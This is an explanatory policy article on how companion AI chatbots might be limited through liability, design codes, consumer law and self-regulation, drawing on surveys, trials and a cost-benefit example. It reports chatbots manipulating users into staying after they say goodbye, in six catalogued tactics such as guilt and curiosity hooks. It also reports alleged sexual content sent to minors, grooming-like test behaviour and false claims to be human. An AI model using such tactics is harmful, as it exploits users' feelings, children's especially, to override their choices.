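# Product liability, design codes and other ways to set limits on how companion AI behaves

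## What companion AI is and who can set limits on it

Companion AI is software that talks with a person as a friend, partner or confidant would. A language model replies to what the user types or says, and the service usually stores enough of past conversations to continue from them in the next one. People use it for amusement, comfort, romance or practice at difficult conversations, and some users are children. Families in the United States have sued over what chatbots wrote to their teenagers, California has passed a law on companion AI, and regulators in several countries have begun asking companies how their products work. These families, lawmakers and regulators all want behavioral limits, which are rules on what a chatbot may say or do, such as a ban on sexual role-play with minors.

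### Companion apps and general assistants

A companion chatbot is an AI system that keeps up a social or emotional relationship with a user over many conversations, though statutes define the term differently. Dedicated companion apps such as Character.AI, Chai and Nomi offer this relationship as the product, and the user picks or builds a character to talk to. Companies market general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for information, writing and work, but many users also turn to them for company.

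eSafety's *Talking to machines*, a survey report from Australia's online safety regulator, separates the two by how companies position them. Companions are sources of connection, friendship and emotional support; assistants are functional tools. The regulator adds that the boundary is blurring, because both now offer memory, personalization and human-like conversation. Its survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, in February and March 2026, bears this out. Some 78% had used an assistant and only 8% a companion, but half of the assistant users had brought it something personal or social, such as a problem with a situation or a wish to talk about their feelings. That is about 39% of all the children, nearly five times the share who had ever tried a companion. The category is a loose one (a question about physical health counts), so the 39% is not a count of friendships with software.

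Limits that apply only to dedicated companion apps miss much of the conduct that worries people, but extending them to any personal conversation would cover nearly every assistant on the market. An article in Tech Policy Press calls this "a genuinely hard drafting problem", and legislatures have addressed it in different ways.

### How many people use chatbots for company

Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, published the newest British figures on November 24 in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). It surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), 81% of the children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among those users, 53% gave schoolwork as a reason and 9% gave company or someone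 to talk to; children could name several reasons. That 9% is about 7% of all children aged 8 to 17 who go online.

bdnews24.com's *Teenagers now rely on AI chatbots to make decisions, survey says* (2026), a news report in Bengali on the same research, has further detail. Of the child users, 35% used a chatbot daily. A little over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had role-played with one, which included asking it to act like a person. Ofcom also surveyed 2,081 adults in Great Britain, of whom 64% had recently used a chatbot. Another 12% figure, for adults who had talked to AI characters, and an 8% figure for mental health purposes are harder to place, since bdnews24.com does not make clear whether they are shares of all adults or only of chatbot users.

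The share of teenagers who role-play (a third) and the share of child users who seek company (9%) can differ this much because, as Children of the Digital Age points out, a child can enjoy a fictional conversation without any attachment, and a child who wants advice may not think of it as companionship. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), an earlier survey, used even vaguer wording. It found that 12% of adults who use AI tools did so for "conversational purposes", rising to 19% among those aged 25 to 34.

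American surveys from the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of almost nine on how many adults use companion AI, mostly because they asked different things. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults what they use chatbots for. One in ten said emotional support, and 4% said companionship, according to The Next Web (2026). In May, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center counted as "AI companion users" people who had used a language model for any of a list of purposes, from romantic chat and companionship when lonely to personal advice and simple amusement. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts their share at 27% of adults who use the internet. The same month, Verasight asked 1,000 adults, "Have you ever used AI companion apps?" In *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), it reports that 35% said yes, including 10% who had done so once.

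Verasight's 35% is hard to reconcile with Pew's 4% unless many of Verasight's respondents were thinking of ordinary assistants or of a single trial. Pew's 4% of American adults and Ofcom's 9% of British child users are better guides to how many people go to a chatbot for company, because the larger figures measure exposure. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) also measures exposure, since it reports that 77% of American teenagers had used either a chatbot or a companion, without separating the two. An autumn 2025 Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers is more useful here. It found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

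*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) estimated that companion platforms receive between 1.1 and 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, and between 46 and 91 million in the UK.

### What determines a chatbot's behavior

Limits on companion AI apply to sentences that nobody has written in advance. Companies influence those sentences at several points, which eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes in unusual detail. The regulator required Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI to describe their practices between July and September 2025, but it did not independently test their answers.

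A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it by training it further on selected examples so that it takes on a particular manner. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all fine-tuned models on their users' past conversations. If a company's fine-tuning favors replies that keep people talking, the model will tend to produce more of them, even if no employee wrote an instruction to do so.

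The company behind a companion app often did not train the model the app uses. About a third of the models Character.AI used were its own, and Chub AI relied entirely on models that members of open platforms had fine-tuned and shared. An app company may not know what went into a model it took from elsewhere, but eSafety still holds it responsible for filtering what users send and preventing harmful replies.

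The system prompt is a standing set of instructions about character, tone and forbidden subjects that the trained model receives with each conversation. Changing it is far cheaper than retraining the model. Nomi, for instance, added a hidden instruction to reject encouragement of self-harm. However, models do not always follow such instructions, and on some apps users write part of the character's description.

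Filters are separate programs or keyword lists that check the user's message before the model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. Character.AI reported filters on user messages across all its models. Chub AI had none on its models' output, and Nomi did not check messages for self-harm or pornography on half of its models. Memory is the store of past conversations and personal details that the service feeds back to the model. It lets a character ask about a user's sick dog, but the character could also use it to bring up the user's loneliness when she tries to leave.

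The interface is everything around the model's text, including labels, notifications, age checks and pop-ups. It is ordinary software that does the same thing each time, so an inspector can check a rule about it by opening the app. A rule about the model's text is harder to check, because the text may comply in most conversations and break the rule in a few. eSafety asked for the error rate of each safety tool. Chub AI had no such figures, Nomi no longer recorded them, Chai answered with "high", "medium" or "low", and Character.AI said its monitoring methods did not translate into an error rate.

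Any limit that protects only minors also depends on age assurance, which means estimating or verifying a user's age. None of the four services had a robust method during those months. They relied on app-store ratings or users' stated ages, so Character.AI's separate under-18 version, which had stricter filters, protected only children who gave their real age.

### The behaviors in dispute

Few people openly defend sexual role-play with minors, but there is disagreement over who must prevent it and how. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reports six lawsuits by families as of October 2025. Three were brought on behalf of girls aged 12 to 14, whose families allege that Character.AI's chatbots sent them sexually abusive content. Developers argue that limits on chatbot output would unconstitutionally restrict speech. Chai and Chub AI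 let users switch sexual and other adult material on or off, which is a reasonable design for adults but a poor one if the company does not know which users are adults.

Companies disagree about how to respond to suicidal users. Character.AI matched messages against a list of terms and directed the user to help. Nomi told eSafety that a properly trained model responds to distress better without a separate detector. eSafety found that Nomi and Chai did not direct users to support when they detected self-harm in a message, and that Chub AI did not look for it.

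A retention message urges a user to stay after the user has said goodbye. For example, a user writes that she is going to bed, and the character replies that it will be lonely and asks whether she really has to go. A filter for sexual or self-harm content would let this reply through because nothing in it is obscene or dangerous. The objection is to its timing, its purpose and its effect when repeated every night. According to Children of the Digital Age, Ofcom's discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), covers risks of this kind, which build over a long exchange and may not appear in any single message.

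Some chatbots claim to be human or to have feelings, even when a label on the screen identifies them as software. Fiction makes these claims harder to regulate, because a user who has set up a detective story does not want the detective to keep announcing that he is a language model. A sensible rule might depend on whether the user sincerely asked if they were talking to a human.

*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* puts the average visit to a companion platform at 3.5 minutes, which suggests that long unbroken sessions are unusual. Most people would therefore never notice a limit on session length, which would affect only a minority of heavy users. Character.AI notified users of its under-18 version after an hour. A notification lets the user choose whether to continue, unlike a compulsory break. Some proposals for "break reminders" could mean either.

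The evidence on whether these behaviors injure people, and how badly, varies a good deal from one behavior to the next.

### Four routes to a limit

| Route | Who decides the limit | When | Who enforces it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tort liability | A judge or jury, in the case before them | After someone is injured | The injured person or the family, by suing | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages, and legal fees |
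| Design codes and statutes | A legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority | Before harm | A regulator or public prosecutor; under some statutes, users as well | Fines and orders to change the service |
| Consumer protection law | A legislature bans unfair or deceptive practices in general; an agency or court decides what counts | The ban comes before harm, its application to a given behavior usually after | Consumer agencies and, in the United States, state attorneys general | Orders to stop, refunds, and penalties in some cases |
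| Self-regulation | The company or an industry body | Whenever it chooses | The company or the industry body | Usually nothing in law, unless the company broke a public promise and so deceived its customers |

A tort is a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Negligence is a tort, and product liability, which makes sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products, is largely part of tort law. American companies usually respond to such claims with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early because the law would give no remedy even if every allegation were true. If the judge denies the motion, the case moves on to gathering evidence, with no finding yet about what happened. In May 2025, a federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of a bereaved family's claims proceed without deciding whether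 the allegations were true.

A regulator's code is a published set of standards that sets out what a service must do to comply with a broader law. Some codes bind companies directly, while regulators and courts use others to judge whether a company has broken the underlying law. The UK's Children's Code, a set of 15 standards under data protection law, is of the second kind. Australia's codes for online services are directly enforceable, and the regulator, eSafety, can ask a court for penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach.

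A regulator can act only on the services its statute covers. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explained that the UK's Online Safety Act did not cover a chatbot that talks only with its own user, does not search multiple websites or databases and cannot generate pornography. A companion app could meet all three conditions and still send a guilt-inducing message whenever its user says goodbye. Ofcom did open an investigation into a companion service run by Novi in January 2026, but it concerned age checks for pornographic material. Novi has nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

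Consumer protection law applies to businesses in general, so it does not depend on a definition of companion chatbots. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into how chatbot makers reduce harm to children, as Bloomberg Government reported.

Self-regulation includes a company's own terms of service and industry standards. In June 2026 the engineering association IEEE published a recommended practice for general-purpose AI that emulates empathy as a user's partner. Tech Policy Press suggests that regulators use it as a starting point for drafting their own rules. Companies can ignore the recommended practice without penalty. Some limits that look voluntary are partly a response to regulators' scrutiny. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and closed its chat to Australian under-18s in early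 2026, a few months after eSafety sent its notice.

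## Stating the limit so that it can be tested

To turn a worry such as "chatbots manipulate children into staying" into a rule, someone must decide whom the rule protects, what event triggers it, which replies break it and how violations would be detected. The rule's terms also need precise definitions. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two figures. One AI developer saw possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of a week's messages, while the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as "companions". These figures may measure different things, because each source chose its own definition of what to count. If a limit on "companionship" or "crisis conversations" left those terms undefined, companies could choose their own definitions too.

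### Three forms of rule

A design standard prescribes a feature, such as a break notice after 60 minutes of conversation, so a judge only has to establish whether the app had it. But a maker can comply fully while the harm continues, for example because users dismiss the notice unread. Most American chatbot bills concentrate on disclosure, including regular reminders that the user is talking to software. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), objects that nearly all users already know this and that knowing it does not change how they respond. *When Compliance Is Not Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of crisis protocols, since a company can have one on file while its chatbot recognizes suicide risk in only some conversations.

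A performance standard sets a maximum failure rate in a defined test and lets the maker choose how to meet it. The maker must measure its own product, and measure it again whenever the model changes. The judge can apply the standard easily, but only because someone else, normally a regulator, has already chosen the test conversations, the marking scheme and the pass mark. Some of the companion companies that eSafety questioned had no error rates to report, so they would have to start by measuring them.

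An open duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care, leaves a judge to decide what it requires after something has gone wrong. The maker has to guess what a court will consider reasonable and keep records of how it dealt with the problem. An open duty can cover conduct that nobody foresaw when it was drafted, which is valuable when the product generates new sentences every day. But it gives engineers very little guidance on what to build, and two judges can interpret it differently.

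### What happens when users say goodbye

The best evidence on retention messages is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School audit of six apps. A language model played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a farewell from a fixed list. The researchers collected 200 replies per app and sorted them by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none.

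The manipulative replies used six tactics. The most common, used in about a third of the replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the departure hurt the character, pressed the user for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The two coders agreed almost perfectly, so this behavior can be defined well enough to count. However, every conversation was new, so the audit cannot show what a character writes to someone who has confided in it for months.

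In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. After a curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. After the other tactics, they stayed for between 42 and 63 seconds. The headline figure, a rise of up to 14 times, looks large because the starting point is close to zero, and the absolute difference in time is under a minute and a half.

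Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the participant had repeated the wish to leave. In a further experiment, manipulative replies worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

Another 1,137 adults each read one of these exchanges and judged the company behind it. They judged clingy and coercive replies harshly, and more of those who read them thought the company deserved to be sued. The curiosity hook, which had kept people in the conversation longest, did the company no measurable damage. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. His data suggest something slightly different, since participants rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but did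 not hold it against the company.

All the participants were adults who had not interacted with the character before, and nobody measured anything after the session ended. The experiments show that retention messages work on adults for a minute or so, but they do not show that the messages cause injury, and they did not test the effect on children.

### The running example in three forms

A ban on retention messages to minors could take any of the three forms. These wordings are illustrations, not the text of any law.

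- Design standard: When a user under 18 says goodbye with any expression on the published list, the chatbot must reply with one of the approved closing sentences and send nothing more until the user writes again.
- Performance standard: Two trained coders shall apply the published definition of a retention message to the chatbot's replies in 1,000 test conversations, each ending with a goodbye from a simulated user under 18. No more than 1% of the replies may meet the definition.
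- Open duty: A provider must take reasonable care that its chatbot does not pressure a user under 18 to continue a conversation that the user has tried to end.

The published definition could list the six tactics from the Harvard audit. The pass mark needs more thought, because chance can decide a close case. If a test allows ten failures in 1,000 conversations, a service with a true failure rate of 1.3% would pass about one time in four. A regulator who wants to be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1% should allow only four. At the same confidence level, Flourish's record of no failures in 200 farewells shows only that its true rate is below about 1.5%.

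Each form misclassifies some cases.

| Case | Sensible outcome | Design standard | Performance standard | Open duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Forbid | Forbids it | Counts it as a failure | May allow it, since people rarely blame the company |
| A user writes "mum's calling me" and the character begs her to stay | Forbid | Misses it, because the list has no such expression | Misses it unless the test includes indirect goodbyes | Forbids it |
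| A user who has talked of suicide writes "goodbye", and the chatbot asks her to stay and talk | Allow, or even require | Forbids it | Counts it as a failure | Allows it |
| In a detective story, the user's character says goodbye and the villain bars the door | Allow | Interrupts the story | Depends on the coders | Probably allows it |
| "Sleep well, tell me tomorrow how the exam went" | Allow | Forbids it unless the sentence is on the approved list | Probably passes it | Allows it |
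| After months of conversation, the character reminds a user how lonely she is without it | Forbid | Forbids it | Misses it if the test accounts have no history | Forbids it, if the conversation ever comes to light |

The most serious error occurs when a user's goodbye is suicidal, because two of the three wordings penalize a plea to stay that might save a life. An exception for users who have shown signs of suicidal intent would correct this, but only on services that look for such signs. Chub AI told eSafety that it did not look for them.

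The missing history is harder to correct. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the mental health risks of chatbots build up over days or weeks, so a test of single replies can miss them. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that runs over many turns, simulates a user who withdraws from other people and becomes almost totally dependent on the chatbot. Its designers deliberately chose behavior so extreme that nobody on either side of the debate would defend a chatbot that encouraged it. That makes the marking easier, but an ordinary plea to stay for five more minutes is much milder. A regulator would need test accounts with weeks of stored conversation and a milder script.

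All three wordings also depend on the user saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for farewells and found them in 11.5% to 23% of conversations, depending on the set. The share passed half in the longest conversations, so the rule would at least apply most often to the heaviest users. On balance, the performance standard suits retention messages best if it includes the suicide exception and realistic test accounts. This is because coders can recognize the behavior and the maker can still let its characters say goodnight in their own words.

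### Trials of attachment and loneliness

Other proposals would cap the length of sessions, restrict a chatbot's memory or stop it from professing feelings. The most informative trial for these proposals is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers adjusted one language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the high end, it joked, simulated emotion and claimed experiences of its own. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths of this adjustment, for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks.

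The warmer versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with the colder ones, and raised their wish for future AI companionship by about the same amount. Neither emotional nor social health changed detectably. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

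Attachment peaked at a moderate setting and fell at the strongest one. The typical model released in 2025 was a little below the peak. A ban on extreme displays of affection would therefore still allow the setting that produced the most attachment. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats made little difference to attachment, so a limit on memory needs another justification, such as privacy. In the trial, nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions, which is a good reason to make the closing sentences approved under the design standard kind.

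Supporters of time limits often cite an earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it more ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less. But the researchers randomized only the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. No group went without a chatbot. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so these results offer little guidance on a break after an hour of use.

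A newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small effect, and that group was still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. General wellbeing did not change. Participants knew how long they had abstained and reported their own feelings, which may have exaggerated the effect.

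Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT chiefly for productivity, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help. If AI use increases loneliness by replacing these requests, a limit on how companions talk will not prevent it. The benefit also did not depend on how many minutes a day people had been using AI, which weakens the case for a daily cap.

Two other studies of companions had different results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use was associated with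 slightly lower wellbeing, and less time with other people in person accounted for most of the association. The survey cannot establish whether the use or the lower wellbeing came first, because it had no random assignment and 63% of participants dropped out.

### Evidence on adolescents

Most proposed limits are meant for minors, for whom the evidence is weakest. A Virginia legislative commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes documented emotional harms among adults and minors, but calls the science on minors limited.

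*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), one of the better experiments, tested the effect of a chatbot's manner. The researchers showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short transcripts in which a chatbot advised a student whose group had ignored her ideas. One chatbot was affectionate and promised always to be there. The other was supportive but mentioned that AI has no feelings. The children more often preferred the affectionate one and felt emotionally closer to it (3.6 against 2.8 on a five-point scale). Those who preferred it had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children.

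This is decent evidence that a warm style attracts vulnerable children in particular, but it doesn't show that the style harms them. The children read the conversations instead of having them, and they answered questions only once. A rule requiring the plainer style might also make chatbots seem less helpful. Kim and colleagues call the two styles similarly helpful, but the average ratings were 4.3 for the affectionate chatbot and 3.9 for the plain one.

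*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up by nearly half in a year, and that most of them had told nobody. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a link between children's mental health and the way they use chatbots, but distress could lead children to chatbots as easily as chatbot use could cause distress.

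*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for studies that follow young users over time and record both their chatbot use and their suicidal thoughts. Until such studies exist, the case for crisis rules rests on individual deaths and on tests in which chatbots responded badly. The review also notes that a small proportion of users credit a companion with preventing a suicide attempt, but warns that users can feel helped by a companion that isn't safe.

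### What a limit can take away

Earlier work by De Freitas and others found that talking to a companion reduces loneliness, apparently because users feel heard. Isolated people may gain most. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that companion use was associated with lower loneliness, especially among people with few human connections, but that those who had become emotionally dependent were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and wellbeing was also strongest among the lonely. By contrast, ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers studying Character.AI users concluded that a companion may reinforce loneliness in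 people with small social networks.

The findings from Guangzhou, Japan and Character.AI are correlations, which cannot separate cause from effect, and the disagreement among them concerns the very people whom a limit would affect most. It is a reason to prefer narrow limits. A ban on retention messages removes very little that users value, since the messages did not make people enjoy the conversation more and Flourish manages without them. Closing companion chat to everyone under 18 would also remove the support that some isolated teenagers get from it. Children told the British government in its 2026 consultation that AI tools had helped them through difficult times, as DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) records. (DSIT is the UK's technology ministry.)

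### Measured harm and moral judgment

The limit with the widest support, keeping under-18s away from sexual role-play with chatbots, has the least experimental evidence behind it. DSIT plans to impose this limit because it believes children "should not be having sexual discussions or relationships with chatbots", which is a sound moral judgment. DSIT cites tests in which chatbots behaved like groomers and a 13-year-old's account of characters turning sexual, but no measurement of what happens to such children later. No ethics board would approve a trial that exposed children to this role-play, and few people would want to wait for one before setting the limit.

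The case against retention messages rests partly on evidence and partly on a moral principle. Researchers have measured the messages' effect on behavior in adults. To conclude that a company wronged a user by getting her to stay 80 seconds longer, we also need the principle that a business should not use a person's feelings to override her decision to leave. Most people would hold that principle more firmly for a child. The case for limiting simulated emotion also rests on both. Kirk and colleagues measured more attachment and a slightly stronger belief that AI is conscious, but no loss of wellbeing over four weeks, so the remaining objection is to the deception.

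Session caps, which supporters present as a health measure, are harder to defend because the link between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation, and the one trial that removed AI altogether found no relation to daily minutes. A legislature that still wants a cap should give it a review date and require companies to share the data needed to test it. A ban on sexual role-play with children needs no such clause, because no trial result would justify repealing it.

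## Choosing between liability after harm and rules before it

Companies can be made to limit retention messages through liability after harm, when an injured user's family sues, or through a rule that applies before anyone is hurt. A company that faces only liability will compare the cost of a safeguard with what it expects to pay in court, and the expected payment can be much smaller than the harm.

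The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it does, whether its victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. In his analysis, knowledge and running costs usually favor liability, while inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit favor regulation. He thought societies' choices between the two had been broadly rational. He was writing about accidents in general, and his four factors do not clearly favor either method for companion AI.

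### Knowledge of the risk

Liability lets the company choose its precautions, which makes sense if the company understands its product best. A companion app's developer has its users' conversations, can test a new filter on half of those users overnight, and knows how much the filter adds to computing costs and how many subscribers it drives away. A regulator sees little of this, and the developer may replace a model within months of the regulator studying it. The regulator's rule also has to cover very different people, from an adult writing a detective story to a lonely 13-year-old, so it will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

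Companies have less of an information advantage over regulators than it seems, though. Some of those that eSafety questioned had no error rates for their own safeguards, and the best count of retention messages came from university researchers. Rare harms are especially hard for one company to notice. If chatbots caused one death a year for every 500,000 young users, an app with 200,000 young users would have one death every two and a half years on average, and the company might not connect it with the product. A regulator that can demand records from every company has a better chance of finding the pattern and could come to know more than the companies about rare injuries, though they probably know more about what safeguards cost.

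### The chance of a lawsuit

Many people whom a companion chatbot injures will never sue. Parents may not know that their child uses one. McBain, Cantor and colleagues found that most young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. An injury that builds up over months may also have other causes, such as bullying or earlier depression, and the family must prove that the chatbot contributed. Nobody will sue over a retention message that takes up 80 seconds of a user's time. A class action can combine many small losses into one case, but it works best when the losses are similar, and people respond to these messages in very different ways.

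Lawyers have to reconstruct most accidents from witnesses and physical evidence, but a companion chatbot's servers usually hold a complete, timestamped record of the conversation, which helps plaintiffs. A child's death also attracts press attention and lawyers who will work for a share of the damages. Liability therefore helps deter the gravest injuries but does very little to deter minor pressure on millions of people.

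### The cost of running each system

For rare harms, liability is often cheaper than regulation, because courts cost money only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to write rules and inspect every service, including those that would never have hurt anyone. However, each lawsuit is expensive, and a regulator of companion apps has far fewer businesses to watch than a regulator of restaurants.

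The cost of enforcing a rule depends heavily on its form, since checking that a product shows break notices costs far less than measuring its failure rate. Rules can also burden users. If a rule for minors leads to age checks, adults may have to hand over an identity document or a face scan. Fear of lawsuits can lead a company to introduce the same checks, but a company facing only liability is free to look for a less intrusive way to protect children.

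### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a companion app has 3 million users under 18 and causes six deaths among them each year, or one for every 500,000. If we value each death at $10 million, the harm is $60 million a year. Suppose also that a safeguard costing $2 million a year would prevent all six deaths. These figures are invented. Nobody has measured the real death rate, and no known safeguard works this well.

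Installing the safeguard would leave society $58 million a year better off. But if the company cares only about money, it compares the safeguard's $2 million annual cost with what it expects to pay in claims. If 5% of the deaths lead to a successful claim for the full $10 million, it expects to pay $3 million a year, so it installs the safeguard. At 2%, it expects to pay $1.2 million, so it saves $800,000 a year by not installing the safeguard, and six children die each year. The company's decision changes at a success rate of about 3.3%, which is the $2 million cost of the safeguard divided by the $60 million harm.

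A court could restore the incentive with punitive damages, which are payments above the victim's loss. At a 2% success rate, each winning family would need to receive about $16.7 million for the safeguard to pay for itself. A legal mandate is more direct because the company must install the safeguard even if few families sue, provided a regulator checks.

A mandate can also do net harm. If the safeguard makes the chatbot so guarded that each of 3 million young users loses $25 of benefit a year, the total loss is $75 million. With the $2 million cost of the safeguard itself, society gives up $77 million to prevent $60 million of harm, a net loss of $17 million. The mandate stops being worthwhile once the lost benefit exceeds about $19 per user.

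| Case | What the company expects to pay without the safeguard | Does it install the safeguard? | Net effect on society if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of deaths lead to a successful claim | $3 million | Yes | $58 million gain |
| 2% of deaths lead to a successful claim | $1.2 million | No | $58 million gain |
| 5%, but the safeguard prevents only three of the six deaths | $3 million, falling to $1.5 million with the safeguard | No, because it would spend $2 million to save $1.5 million | $28 million gain |
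| 5%, but the company has only $5 million | About $1.3 million | No | $58 million gain |
| The law requires a safeguard that costs each user $25 of benefit | Does not matter | Yes | $17 million loss |

Negligence law could in principle avoid the error in the last row, because a court that weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk should find that the company acted reasonably in leaving this safeguard out. In practice, a jury may still find the company liable, because it will hear from grieving parents but not from the 3 million children who would each have lost a little if the safeguard had been in place.

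Many people will refuse to weigh $25 of enjoyment against a child's life. They are right about sexual role-play with minors, because any "benefit" from it should count for nothing. But a legislature that bans all minors from companion chat without counting the support some of them would lose could do more harm than good.

### Companies that cannot pay

A court can order a company to pay $10 million, but the family that sued cannot collect more than the company has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A company with few assets risks only those assets, however many people it injures, so it has too little reason to take care.

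In the example, suppose that 5% of claims succeed but the company has only $5 million. With six deaths, the chance of at least one successful claim is about 26%. The company would lose all $5 million in that case, but it can't lose more than it has. Its expected loss is therefore about $1.3 million, so it skips the $2 million safeguard. Any company with less than about $7.5 million would do the same.

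Start-ups are particularly likely to be unable to pay damages. They run on investors' money, and a company that has plenty of cash when a child is injured may have spent it by the time a court gives judgment. Google and Meta could pay any plausible award for a death. Liability therefore puts more pressure on the large companies behind general assistants than on a small app that sells only companionship.

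Regulation solves the problem of insolvent companies only if it acts before the harm, because an insolvent company cannot pay a fine any more easily than it can pay damages. An inspection or an order to switch off a feature works regardless of how much money the company has.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

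Character.AI says that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy, but it would have been in trouble without them because its computing bills were nearly twice its best monthly revenue. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays these figures from the news site 404 Media, which took them from the chief executive's declaration.

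Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its platform in a December bankruptcy auction, with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain of the company's legal claims. The two sales would bring in less than $45 million in cash, and the company's debts exceed $50 million, though the comparison is rough because a buyer can take over some debts. The bid for the platform would cover three awards of $10 million each. Neither sale is final, and the bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

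Character.AI and Google had already agreed in principle, in January 2026, to settle several lawsuits brought by families, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability (Fortune, 2026). The Garcia case was settled and dismissed in October, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). Without the terms, it is unclear how much each defendant paid, and nothing published shows that the bankruptcy left these families with less than they were owed.

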